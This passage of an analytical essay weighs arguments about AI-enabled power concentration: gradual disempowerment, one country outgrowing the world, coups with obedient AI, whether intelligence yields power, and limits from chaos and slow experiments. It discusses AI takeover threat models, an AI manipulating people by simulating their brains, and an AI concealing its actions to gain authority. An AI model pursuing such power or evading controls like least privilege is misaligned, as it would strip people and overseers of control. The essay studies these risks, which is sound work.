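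She expects the routes to reinforce each other. Wealth buys political influence, political influence makes a power grab easier, and a public that can't follow events would struggle to stop either. The experts she consulted disagree about which route matters most.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, she describes how the United States might end up if they combined. Elections still take place, but AI systems play a large part in choosing the candidates, and they favour people whom the big technology companies like. Nobody has a job, so voters elect whoever promises the most generous state payments. Voters are getting richer and have little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. By the definition used here, the oligarchs control society, even though there was no military coup.

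### When governments no longer need their citizens

That scenario is close to what Jan Kulveit and colleagues call "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. Nobody has to plot a takeover. Companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and governments replace officials because AI is faster. Each decision makes sense on its own, but together they leave ordinary people with little influence over institutions that used to depend on them. The process could end with a few people in control of society, but Hadshar notes that in the most extreme version all humans lose power, including the owners of the AI.

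Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine look at one part of this process, the incentives of governments, in *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have governments that answer less to their people. A government funded by income tax has a selfish reason to want its citizens healthy, educated and employed, because such people produce more and pay more tax, while a government funded by oil can neglect them without losing much revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect as oil. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, politicians would have a strong reason to please those companies and a weaker one to please voters.

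Not every country with natural resources has gone this way. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. Botswana found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence. It has held regular elections since, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. Both countries had elections before they had the money. Today's democracies would be in the same position if AI became their main source of revenue, which is some reason for optimism.

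But oil replaces only the citizens' taxes. Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, drive trains, collect taxes and serve in the army, and they could bring the country to a halt if a government cancelled an election. With enough AI, a government might need neither their taxes nor their work, which has never been true of any country. Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings then "won't have any bite", because the economy and the army would carry on without the people who took part in them. She also worries that events could move too fast for a vote every four or five years to have much effect.

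Norway and Botswana suggest that a country's early choices matter. While voters still have something to withhold, they can demand laws that give them a share of the income from AI and make the companies answerable to parliament. A later government could repeal those laws, and by then voters would have only their votes to stop it. The argument from incentives shows that democracy would lose one of its supports, but it has others, such as courts, habits and politicians who believe in elections.

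### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An actor who became rich enough might not need to influence existing institutions at all. Hadshar calls this "outgrowing the world", which means becoming much richer than everyone else put together. A made-up example shows how it could happen. Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share, and AI lets it grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. After *t* years its share is

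$$\frac{0.25 \times 1.30^{t}}{0.25 \times 1.30^{t} + 0.75 \times 1.03^{t}}$$

| Years | Share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 15 | 92% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 25 | 99.1% |

The country passes 99% of world output after about 24 and a half years. By then its economy is more than 600 times as large as when it started. The rest of the world has also doubled its output, so people elsewhere are better off in absolute terms, but they have become unimportant to the world economy.

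The result depends almost entirely on how large the gap between the growth rates is and how long it lasts. If other countries copied enough of the leader's technology to grow by 20% a year, the leader would need about 71 years to reach 99%. If they caught up completely after ten years, the leader would stay at 77%. The example assumes that a leading AI developer could keep its lead, but how long it could do so is a separate question.

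Tom Davidson examines these assumptions in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He supposes that once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth keeps speeding up instead of following a rate fixed in advance. Larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones, so an early lead widens without any further advantage. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

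Trade among the other countries makes it harder for the leader to outgrow them. Countries that trade freely grow together, and larger trading blocs grow faster. In Davidson's model, a country with 25% of world output can't outgrow the others if they trade with each other, because they form a bloc three times its size. It would have to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if American output became eight times larger relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73%.

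The leader would also have to cut its rivals off from its technology, which would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and an American government that stopped trading would have to work out how to build those machines from scratch. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, and if its economy were doubling every year, it would recover quickly.

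The objection that troubles Davidson most is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American companies would want to sell AI services to German factories, because the Germans have the machines and the workers. Those factories would then build the new robots, and German engineers could take them apart. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one participant answered that copying would be too slow. If AI made the leader's technology advance a hundred times faster than normal, engineers working at human speed would finish copying a product long after it was obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI as well. He conceded that a six-month lead might still be decisive if AI were improving fast enough, but argued that companies like ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait and deal with the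 leader's rival.

The leading country could also face political obstacles. Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop it. Its government would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad, and many citizens would dislike impoverishing friendly democracies. The winners would also have reason to fear each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, of whom 51 band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to band together in the first place.

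He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to keep its technology to itself. He thinks one way this might happen is that a small group first stages a coup and then runs the whole economy with obedient AI. In that case the group would already control a society before it outgrew the world. And if the leading country remained a democracy, 99% of world output could belong to 300 million voters, none of whom had much control individually. It would be different if a single company outgrew the world, which Davidson considers less likely but "strikingly plausible".

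### How capable the AI would have to be

Much of this case doesn't depend on AI being smarter than people. To replace a soldier, a tax inspector or a clerk, an AI system has to do the job about as well, for less money, and follow instructions. A controller could gain enormous power from AI workers of average ability. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't become much better than trained humans at persuasion or political forecasting, that doesn't answer the argument about replacing human cooperation.

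Other parts do need AI that is better than the opposition's. A group with exclusive access has an advantage in strategy only if its AI gives better advice than its opponents can get elsewhere. Taking over an army's machines from outside, or building a secret force to defeat it, would require a very large technical lead. Davidson and colleagues write mostly about AI that surpasses top human experts in areas like these. In early 2025 they thought all the dangers they described required AI far more capable than what existed then. Hadshar also told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be very worried about extreme power concentration if AI stayed at its current level. But she doesn't think such concentration would require runaway self-improvement, because she expects large gaps between developers even without it.

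Even average human ability is hard to reach across almost every job, including physical ones. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1, but such robots can't yet match people at most tasks. In a 2023 survey led by Grace, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that all jobs would actually be automated by 2116. The second date is more relevant to this argument, because workers who could be replaced but haven't been can still go on strike.

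Partial automation might even give some people more leverage. Hadshar notes that if AI did nearly everything, the few tasks left to humans could become bottlenecks for the whole economy and so very valuable, at least for a while. This leverage matters less when someone is seizing power than when they are trying to keep it. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a capital, so a would-be ruler might need to automate only a small part of the army. To stay in power, he would still need people to run the power stations, ports and hospitals, unless AI could do those jobs too.

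## The objection that power rests on authority, trust and many different abilities

The coup scenarios mostly begin with a president, a general or a company boss who already commands people. Patel doesn't think such people gained their positions by reasoning better than everyone else. His first definition of intelligence made Stalin the most intelligent person ever, so he tried a narrower one, skill with abstract concepts. He noticed that the people with the most of this skill aren't in charge: "The physicists are not running the world." He suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

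In his view, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump can give orders to the American government because hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. A president who leaves office loses most of this power overnight, though he is no less clever than he was the day before. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. (Diplomacy is an odd example, since players win it largely by making promises to each other and breaking them.)

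If Patel is right, a company with a brilliant AI could have excellent plans but nobody willing to carry them out. An AI can't acquire authority the way it can learn chemistry, because authority depends on what other people accept. But what people accept can change quickly. The plotters in Singh's study of coups had no right to command the rest of the army, but other officers went along with them once they believed that everyone else would.

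Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He doubts only that companies are building such a mind when they train AI to write software.

### Automated firms instead of a single mastermind

Patel thinks intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. Patel thinks this is because people in smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise themselves to build things like semiconductors. The inventor Richard Trevithick died poor, but Britain gained a lot from having many people like him. Rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores, so the comparison between nations is weaker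 evidence than it looks.

From this he concludes that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and he thinks this more likely than one AI out-thinking the world. Much of the original worry still applies. A firm that beats all its competitors on price and quality can win customers without the public trusting it with authority, since people often buy from companies they dislike. If automated firms took most of the market, their owners would receive much of the income that workers receive now, which is the second of Hadshar's routes to extreme power concentration.

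The remaining worry depends on who owns the firms. If hundreds of automated firms compete, they have to pass most of their savings on to customers, and no owner gains much power. If there are only three firms, their owners could become rich enough to dominate politics. Either way, market competition is slower and more visible than a secret plot, and governments can tax a company or break it up if they act before they depend on it.

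### Intelligence as many abilities

Patel's physicists and politicians are good at different things, and some critics think this is true of minds in general. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*, Kelly (2017) objects to the usual picture of intelligence as a single line that runs from small animals through geniuses to superintelligent machines. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but few of its other abilities are impressive. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless as a general description, since a machine can be far ahead of people in some respects and behind them in others.

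If he is right, we can infer little about one ability from progress in another. Training that makes an AI better at finding bugs in software won't necessarily make it better at judging whether a general will stay loyal. An AI can also do well on an exam without having the other abilities a job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. They think the score is very weak evidence of whether it could practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, and lawyers also need practical skills that are much harder to measure.

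Kelly goes further and claims that designers must always trade one ability off against another, so a mind built to do everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. This claim has held up poorly, because he wrote before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and a single model can now translate a contract and write a program. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a "ladder of generality", on which each new method lets programmers handle more tasks with less work on each.

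They add that the ladder has helped much less where mistakes can do serious harm and nobody can simulate the task well. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours to beat every human at chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone. Politics is closer to driving than to chess, because nobody can practice handling a constitutional crisis a million times.

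Kelly also says that machines as a class can beat people at any physical feat, though no single machine beats an average person at everything. This weakens his objection if the question is whether people who control AI could control society. A factory owner doesn't need one machine that can do everything, and someone who controls AI could likewise use one system for hacking and another for drafting laws. That person would still have to make the systems work together, but that is easier than building one mind that is best at everything.

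### What studies of human leaders have found

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 separate samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between people's intelligence and their leadership, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.27 after they corrected for a limitation of such studies, whose participants vary less in intelligence than the general public, which hides part of the relationship. If both qualities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will also be the better leader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

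They also found a stronger correlation in studies that measured how intelligent a leader seemed to others than in studies that used written tests. This fits Patel's view fairly well, since a reputation for being clever is a form of trust. Timothy Judge gave a similar explanation for politicians in the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004). He said politicians have to win over the public to get their programmes through, so those who can't present a compelling vision will fail. He thought Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan had little in common as leaders except charisma, which he attributed partly to both being extroverts.

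But Patel's observation about physicists would hold even if intelligence mattered much more than this. Suppose we pick someone who is one in a million as a leader, which puts them about 4.75 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between intelligence and leadership is *r*, their IQ will on average be

$$100 + 15 \times r \times 4.75$$

| Correlation | Average IQ of a one-in-a-million leader | Share of the public with a higher IQ |
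|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 119 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.5 | 136 | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.7 | 150 | about 1 in 2,300 |

Even if intelligence and power had a correlation of 0.7, which psychologists would call very strong, a country of 300 million would contain about 130,000 people more intelligent than its typical one-in-a-million leader. Reasoning can therefore matter a great deal even though the most powerful people aren't the best reasoners. Other things matter too, and the most powerful people were lucky in several of them at once.

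Too much intelligence might even do a leader harm. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that people follow someone cleverer than themselves only if they can still understand them, and he put the limit at about one standard deviation. A leader also has to worry about anyone more intelligent, who may criticise them. For a leader who is *z* standard deviations above the group's average, the share of people who understand and look up to them, minus the share who can criticise them, is

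$$\left[\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)\right] - \left[1 - \Phi(z)\right]$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. This is largest when *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points above the average of the group.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the idea on middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. They collected 2,905 sets of ratings of 379 managers from subordinates, colleagues and bosses, but had complete data, including a 12-minute intelligence test, for only 171 of the managers. They expected ratings to peak at an IQ of about 124. The actual peak was at about 120, and ratings fell beyond that.

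The decline in ratings was clear above a score of 128, but only about ten of the 171 managers would have scored that high, given that the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The ratings also measure whether people thought a manager led well, which may differ from whether the manager did. Antonakis and colleagues mention that the most brilliant American presidents seem to have performed best in office but won their elections by the narrowest margins. They quote a psychologist's cynical remark from 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand."

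Sweden has better data, because for decades its army tested nearly every man at 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the results for 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 later ran companies. Half of the chief executives of large companies were in the top 17% for cognitive ability, which means an IQ of about 114 or higher. Fewer than a fifth were in the top 5%. The best predictor of who became a chief executive was a score that army psychologists gave after interviewing each man about traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Cognitive ability came second and height third, so Patel's remark about height doesn't hold for Swedish chief executives, though it may or may not hold for dictators.

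When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, the typical large-company chief executive was in the top 5% of men. But more than a hundred times as many male managers had a better combination and didn't run a large company during the seven years of the study. The researchers conclude that the traits may be necessary to reach the top but aren't sufficient. Some of these managers may not have wanted the job. According to Science Norway, Samuli Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the most intelligent people may decide the money isn't worth the stress and uncertainty. If that is true, the figures understate how much intelligence helps people who do want power.

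Politicians are a closer comparison. Some economic models suggest that less competent people have more reason to enter politics because they give up less by leaving their other careers. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction with data on Swedish municipal politicians and members of the national parliament, and found that it was wrong, at least for Sweden. An earlier draft reported that municipal politicians were on average significantly smarter than the population and better leaders. The advantage remained when the researchers took family background into account, so it wasn't just that privileged families produce both politicians and high test scores. Sweden is unusually well governed, and a study in a country where people buy or inherit office might find something else.

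### From human leaders to machines

Taken together, the studies support the modest claim that intelligence helps people gain positions of power but that other things help at least as much. They say much less about AI systems that are far outside the human range. In a primary school, IQ might tell you very little about which of the teachers will become head. It doesn't follow that mental ability has nothing to do with why the teachers run the school and the five-year-olds don't. (Nor is ability the whole explanation, since the law gives teachers authority over the children, and a brilliant five-year-old wouldn't have it either.)

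The correlation of 0.27 between test scores and leadership in humans could understate the link for AI, but it could also overstate it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an IQ score partly reflects abilities that the test didn't measure. AI developers can train a system to be superb at mathematics without giving it the other abilities a mathematician would usually have.

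The most common reply to Patel is that social skill is also a mental ability, and that an AI could learn it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay argued that human societies have to divide abilities among different people. A brilliant physicist may be bad with people, while a politician with great authority may not know what technology would let him do with it. An AI could combine the physicist's understanding with the politician's social skill, and thousands of copies could work together. The commenter assumes that the right training data for political skill exists. Speeches and memoirs are plentiful, but most of what powerful people say to each other in private is never written down.

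An AI might also avoid the problem of being too clever for its followers. Simonton's formula assumes that a leader doesn't simplify his message, because some listeners could find that condescending and others unsophisticated. Antonakis and colleagues note that if a leader could make himself understood by everyone without putting anyone off, more intelligence would always help, though each increase would help less. A chatbot talks to people one at a time, so it can explain the same policy differently to a professor and to a teenager. Or the AI could write speeches for a charming human with an IQ of 120.

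These replies address the part of Patel's objection about skill, but authority is harder to learn. No amount of social skill makes an AI eligible to be president. Voters might like and admire an AI and still refuse to be governed by it. To gain authority, an AI would need to work through a human who had it, or conceal what it was doing.

### Where capability turns into power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. They think that greater capability doesn't automatically bring an AI system more power, because people decide what each system may do. This suggests that people could stop AI systems from becoming powerful without having to stop improving them. An engineer can apply the principle of "least privilege" from computer security and give a system access only to what its task requires. She can also make its actions reversible, so that someone can undo a mistake.

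Regulators can intervene as well. Cruise, a self-driving car company that put its cars on the road more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Its cars couldn't carry passengers without permission, however capable they were. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will often favour keeping AI under control too, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They don't expect people to approve every decision an AI makes, since anyone who tried would end up approving things without reading them or lose customers to a less careful competitor.

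This is a decent answer to the fear that AI systems will gain power by themselves, but a much weaker one if the danger is whoever controls them. Least privilege works because the person who grants access wants to limit the system. A president who wants an AI to search every citizen's tax records will order his officials to give it access, and he may have the legal right to do so. The decision about access, which was supposed to keep capability separate from power, is then made by the person who stands to gain the power.

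Narayanan and Kapoor's view of intelligence makes this problem worse. They say AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI, and that humans became powerful through knowledge and technology, with little biological change. In that sense, they write, modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. But then people with very good AI might have a similar advantage over people without it.

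They see at least part of this problem. They consider a company so powerful that an accident with its AI could bring down civilisation, and argue that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident. They propose keeping AI decentralised and making society more resilient. They leave military AI out of their analysis because so much about it is secret. That is reasonable for one essay, but it excludes the army, where Davidson and colleagues expect the most dangerous kind of obedience.

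### Controllers who already have authority

Patel's objection is weakest against people who already have the authority and trust that he says power rests on. A president has authority and considerable trust, but not enough staff who will do exactly as they are told. An AI workforce could supply them. If Patel is right about where power comes from, it makes more sense to worry about heads of government than about programmers in a laboratory.

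Dean Ball described the appeal of AI agents that follow orders in March 2025, shortly before he joined the White House and became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan. He wrote that a chief executive's order now loses something at each level of management, but that soon a boss will be able to say "jump" and perhaps millions of AI agents will ask how high. He noted "with interest" that the technology was arriving just as Republicans were promoting the theory of the unitary executive, which he described as the idea that the president exercises his powers absolutely.

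The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi quote this passage in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026) and think Ball has misunderstood what officials do. They build on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which argued that large AI models are better understood as a way for people to use information that others have gathered than as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi compare AI to markets and bureaucracies. Each makes a complicated society manageable by summarising it, as a price or a census category does, and each summary leaves things out.

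Farrell and Shalizi first argue that an order from the top rarely settles what to do. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. No formula could determine how many tractors a tank was worth, so the board's officials had to negotiate. A ruler who replaced such officials with AI would face the same choices, and the AI would have no objective way to make them either. Farrell and Shalizi add that lower officials often know things about local conditions that their superiors don't, so some of the distortion that Ball complains about is useful.

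These critics also doubt that AI would show a ruler what is really happening. China's leaders have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the statistics. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain that people needed to live on, and over 30 million starved. If China's leaders today asked an AI for its assessment, officials could try to influence the documents it reads. AI surveillance has a similar weakness. To predict unrest, a system needs examples of people showing their discontent, and a government that punishes them for it gets fewer examples.

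The famine shows how terribly a government can fail when it doesn't know what is going on, but it counts against the hope that ignorance will limit a ruler's power, because the Communist Party survived it and still governs China. A ruler can make a society's most important decisions very badly and still be the one who makes them. Competing goals may also be less of a problem for a dictator than for a ministry. If he cares above all about staying in office, he can let the AI neglect everything else until the neglect threatens him.

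The argument about information is stronger, because rulers do fall to revolts and plots they failed to see coming. Replacing officials with machines would remove some of the people who mislead a ruler, but the machines would still depend on what frightened citizens chose to reveal. Farrell and Shalizi say that AI might well strengthen central officials, and that cheap small models would spread power more widely than expensive large ones. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect. That bet covers AI developed from today's language models and working alongside human officials, who can still pursue their own interests. It applies less to a government that has replaced nearly all of them.

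## The objection from physical limits and the cost of acting

People who raise this objection usually accept that AI will be very intelligent, but they doubt that a lack of intelligence is what delays most large projects. A ruler who replaced nearly all his officials with obedient AI that never slept would still have to wait for concrete to set, for factories to fill orders and for crops to grow.

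In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about the good AI could do, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it is out of planes. He suggests judging the returns to intelligence in the same way, and also asking how soon they would arrive.

He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He doesn't believe they would transform the world within days, but he doesn't believe they would add very little either. He lists five things that would hold them back:

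- The world moves at its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever scientist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data can be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but their accelerators haven't produced enough data to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complicated to untangle, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
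- People have laws and habits that they are slow to change. These have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, both of which work.
- Physical laws set absolute limits. A chip, for example, can hold only so many transistors.

Extra intelligence can speed up some work in a field much more than other work. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took them another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks researchers could make hundreds of similar discoveries by seeing the right connections, and that enough talented researchers could make them at no less than ten times the present rate. A drug based on one of these discoveries would still need trials, which can take years to show whether patients live longer.

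A would-be ruler could ignore some of the human limits on the list. Amodei has in mind an AI that wouldn't want to break laws or hurt people, but a dictator could test a drug on prisoners without the paperwork for a clinical trial. That would save time on paperwork, but the drug would take just as long to show its effects.

Amodei also expects AI to be heavily constrained at first, then to find ways around more and more of the limits, except for physical laws. Intelligent systems could build a bigger particle accelerator to supply missing data, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. Most of the limits on his list would then only delay progress. Besides physical laws, chaos is the most likely to be a permanent limit, because it restricts what anyone can know, however long they work on the problem.

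### Chaos and the limits of prediction

A system is chaotic if small errors in what we know about it grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. He imagines a ball bouncing between three round disks, each with radius *R* and at least a distance *L* from the others. Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small sideways distance *d*. Two paths that far apart hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles, so they leave in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the two paths are at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart as before. After *N* bounces, an initial error of *d*₀ has therefore grown to at least

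$$d_N = \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^{N} d_0$$

For disks with a radius of 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, the error grows fivefold with every bounce. If we start with an error the width of an atom, it grows like this:

| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces, the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. More thought wouldn't help, because the rules of the ball's motion are simple and we already know them. Better instruments would help only a little. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, we could predict the ball's path for about three bounces, and a camera a million times more accurate would add fewer than nine.

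Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful for several days, but after about ten days they become worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that time of year. That guess is still useful because averages can be predictable when individual events aren't.

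AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories about AI takeover. In one story, an AI says something that makes its operator use a slightly different tone with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan that chain, because at some point the chain would depend on something chaotic. But few people who worry about AI rely on stories like this.

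The argument about persuasion is more relevant to power. AI Impacts suggests that chaos in the brain might make it harder than some have feared for an AI to manipulate you by simulating your brain, trying thousands of arguments on the simulation and using the one that worked. Groups of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing large in less than a second, so the simulation might soon stop behaving like you. AI Impacts is tentative about how far chaos affects what people do, and the page's author hadn't yet compared the argument with the obvious evidence, which is how well humans have managed to brainwash each other.

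Even if the argument is right, the ability it rules out is greater than a would-be ruler needs. For example, a political party choosing between two leaflets only needs to know which one wins more votes, and it can find out by sending each to a few thousand people. It doesn't have to know how one particular voter will react.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because nobody can predict the details and everyone has to use rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that humans aided by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the advantage of intelligence but doubts that the advantage falls close to zero, since people are also bad at many things that don't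 seem inherently unpredictable.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that if chaos made planning hopeless, humans couldn't plan either, but they do, because much of the world is regular enough to predict. So the argument from chaos works only if humans have already found nearly all of these regularities, and there is no good reason to believe they have.

A further reply is that we can sometimes control what we can't predict. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. Heninger gives a similar example from professional pinball, where good players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it with the flippers and aiming it at a ramp that brings it back to them. A government might likewise control unrest without forecasting next year's riots, if it can get police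 to any street within ten minutes. Chaos is therefore a serious problem for a long secret plan in which each step depends on the one before, but a much smaller one for somebody who can watch what happens and keep making corrections.

### A model of slow experiments

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to calculate how much intelligence helps when every idea must be tested. He does research at Pfizer, and in the drug industry it can take weeks to make a promising molecule, months to check whether it is toxic and years to test it on patients.

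In his model, an agent chooses which hypothesis to test next, and a share *r* of the available hypotheses are productive. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent recognises the best hypothesis and picks it. Otherwise it picks at random and finds a productive one with probability *r*. Its overall chance of picking a productive hypothesis is

$$\pi = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

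To compare two agents, we divide one chance by the other. For a very intelligent agent with β = 0.9 and an ordinary one with β = 0.1, the results are:

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Chance for β = 0.9 | Chance for β = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.9001 | 0.1009 | 8.9 |

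Intelligence adds little if half of all ideas work, because guessing is then a decent strategy. If almost none of them work, guessing is useless and only insight counts, and the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1).

This ceiling depends on how much insight we think people have. No agent can have a β above 1, so if human researchers recognise the best idea one time in ten, nothing could be more than ten times as good at choosing. But on a problem where they recognise it one time in a thousand, a perfect chooser could be up to a thousand times as good. Luuk also simulated an agent that chose almost entirely at random, and it took up to 82 times as long as the one with β = 0.9. The model implies a ceiling, but we would have to measure human insight to know whether that ceiling is low.

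For the simulations, Luuk mixed 100 potentially useful hypotheses with 900 useless ones. The agent could test some of the useful ones only after confirming others, as scientists often have to do. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 units in the physical one. The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the progress it could:

| Agent | Digital setting | Physical setting |
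|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (β = 0.1) | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Very intelligent (β = 0.9) | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect chooser (β = 1) | 9.4 | 902 |

The ordinary agent in the digital setting finished about ten times sooner than the perfect chooser in the physical one. This illustrates how slow experiments can matter more than intelligence, but it isn't evidence that they do. The perfect chooser took about 95 times as long in the physical setting as in the digital one mainly because Luuk set each physical test to take 100 times as long.

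He also ran the digital simulation with ten important steps that required permission, each taking 20 times as long as a normal test. The ordinary agent's time rose from 90 to 146 units, while the very intelligent agent's rose from 10.5 to 51.5, so its speed-up fell from 8.6 to 2.8. Waiting for permission made up most of the faster agent's total because it had wasted little time before. How much this would slow a real controller depends on who gives permission, since a start-up might need approval from a dozen agencies that a president might be able to give directly.

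The model's main weakness is its assumption that intelligence helps an agent choose between tests but never design better ones. A clever scientist might invent a faster test, find a cheap substitute for an expensive one, or settle several questions with one experiment. If AI made each physical test ten times faster, the perfect chooser's 902 units would fall to about 90. Luuk recognises that this assumption is his strongest, and answers that somebody would have to test the new method too. That is true, but they would have to do so only once, and every later experiment could then be faster.

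The simulated agents also test one hypothesis at a time, whereas a real organisation could run thousands of experiments at once. Luuk says this wouldn't make any single experiment shorter, and that discoveries often have to be made in a certain order. How much the order matters depends on the field. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Parallel tests would also make intelligence less important, because someone who could test every idea at once wouldn't need to choose well between them, and the advantage would go to whoever owned the most laboratories.

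A superintelligence might avoid some experiments by reasoning from what is already known, and Bostrom suggested that it could work out a lot from very little evidence. Luuk replies with the example of the Higgs boson. Physicists predicted the particle in 1964 but couldn't be certain it existed until they detected it in 2012. Someone who wants power doesn't always need that much certainty, though. Many generals have acted on plans that had less than a 70% chance of working.

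### What it costs to act

Even a perfect plan takes resources to carry out, and the work is hard to hide. An AI can design an army of drones in private with only computers and electricity, but its controller needs money, metal, energy, factories and people to run them before the drones can be built. Suppliers will notice the orders, and neighbouring countries will notice the factories. If they guess what the drones are for, they can stop selling parts, build their own drones or attack before the army is ready.

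Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, treats power as something that an AI has to buy. He starts from an economic model called the jungle, in which nobody trades and the strong take whatever they want from the weak. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1, and a person with strength *s* owns an amount of resources *f*(*s*). The AI starts with no strength but can buy a strength of *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*), and it can then take everything from everyone weaker. This leaves it with

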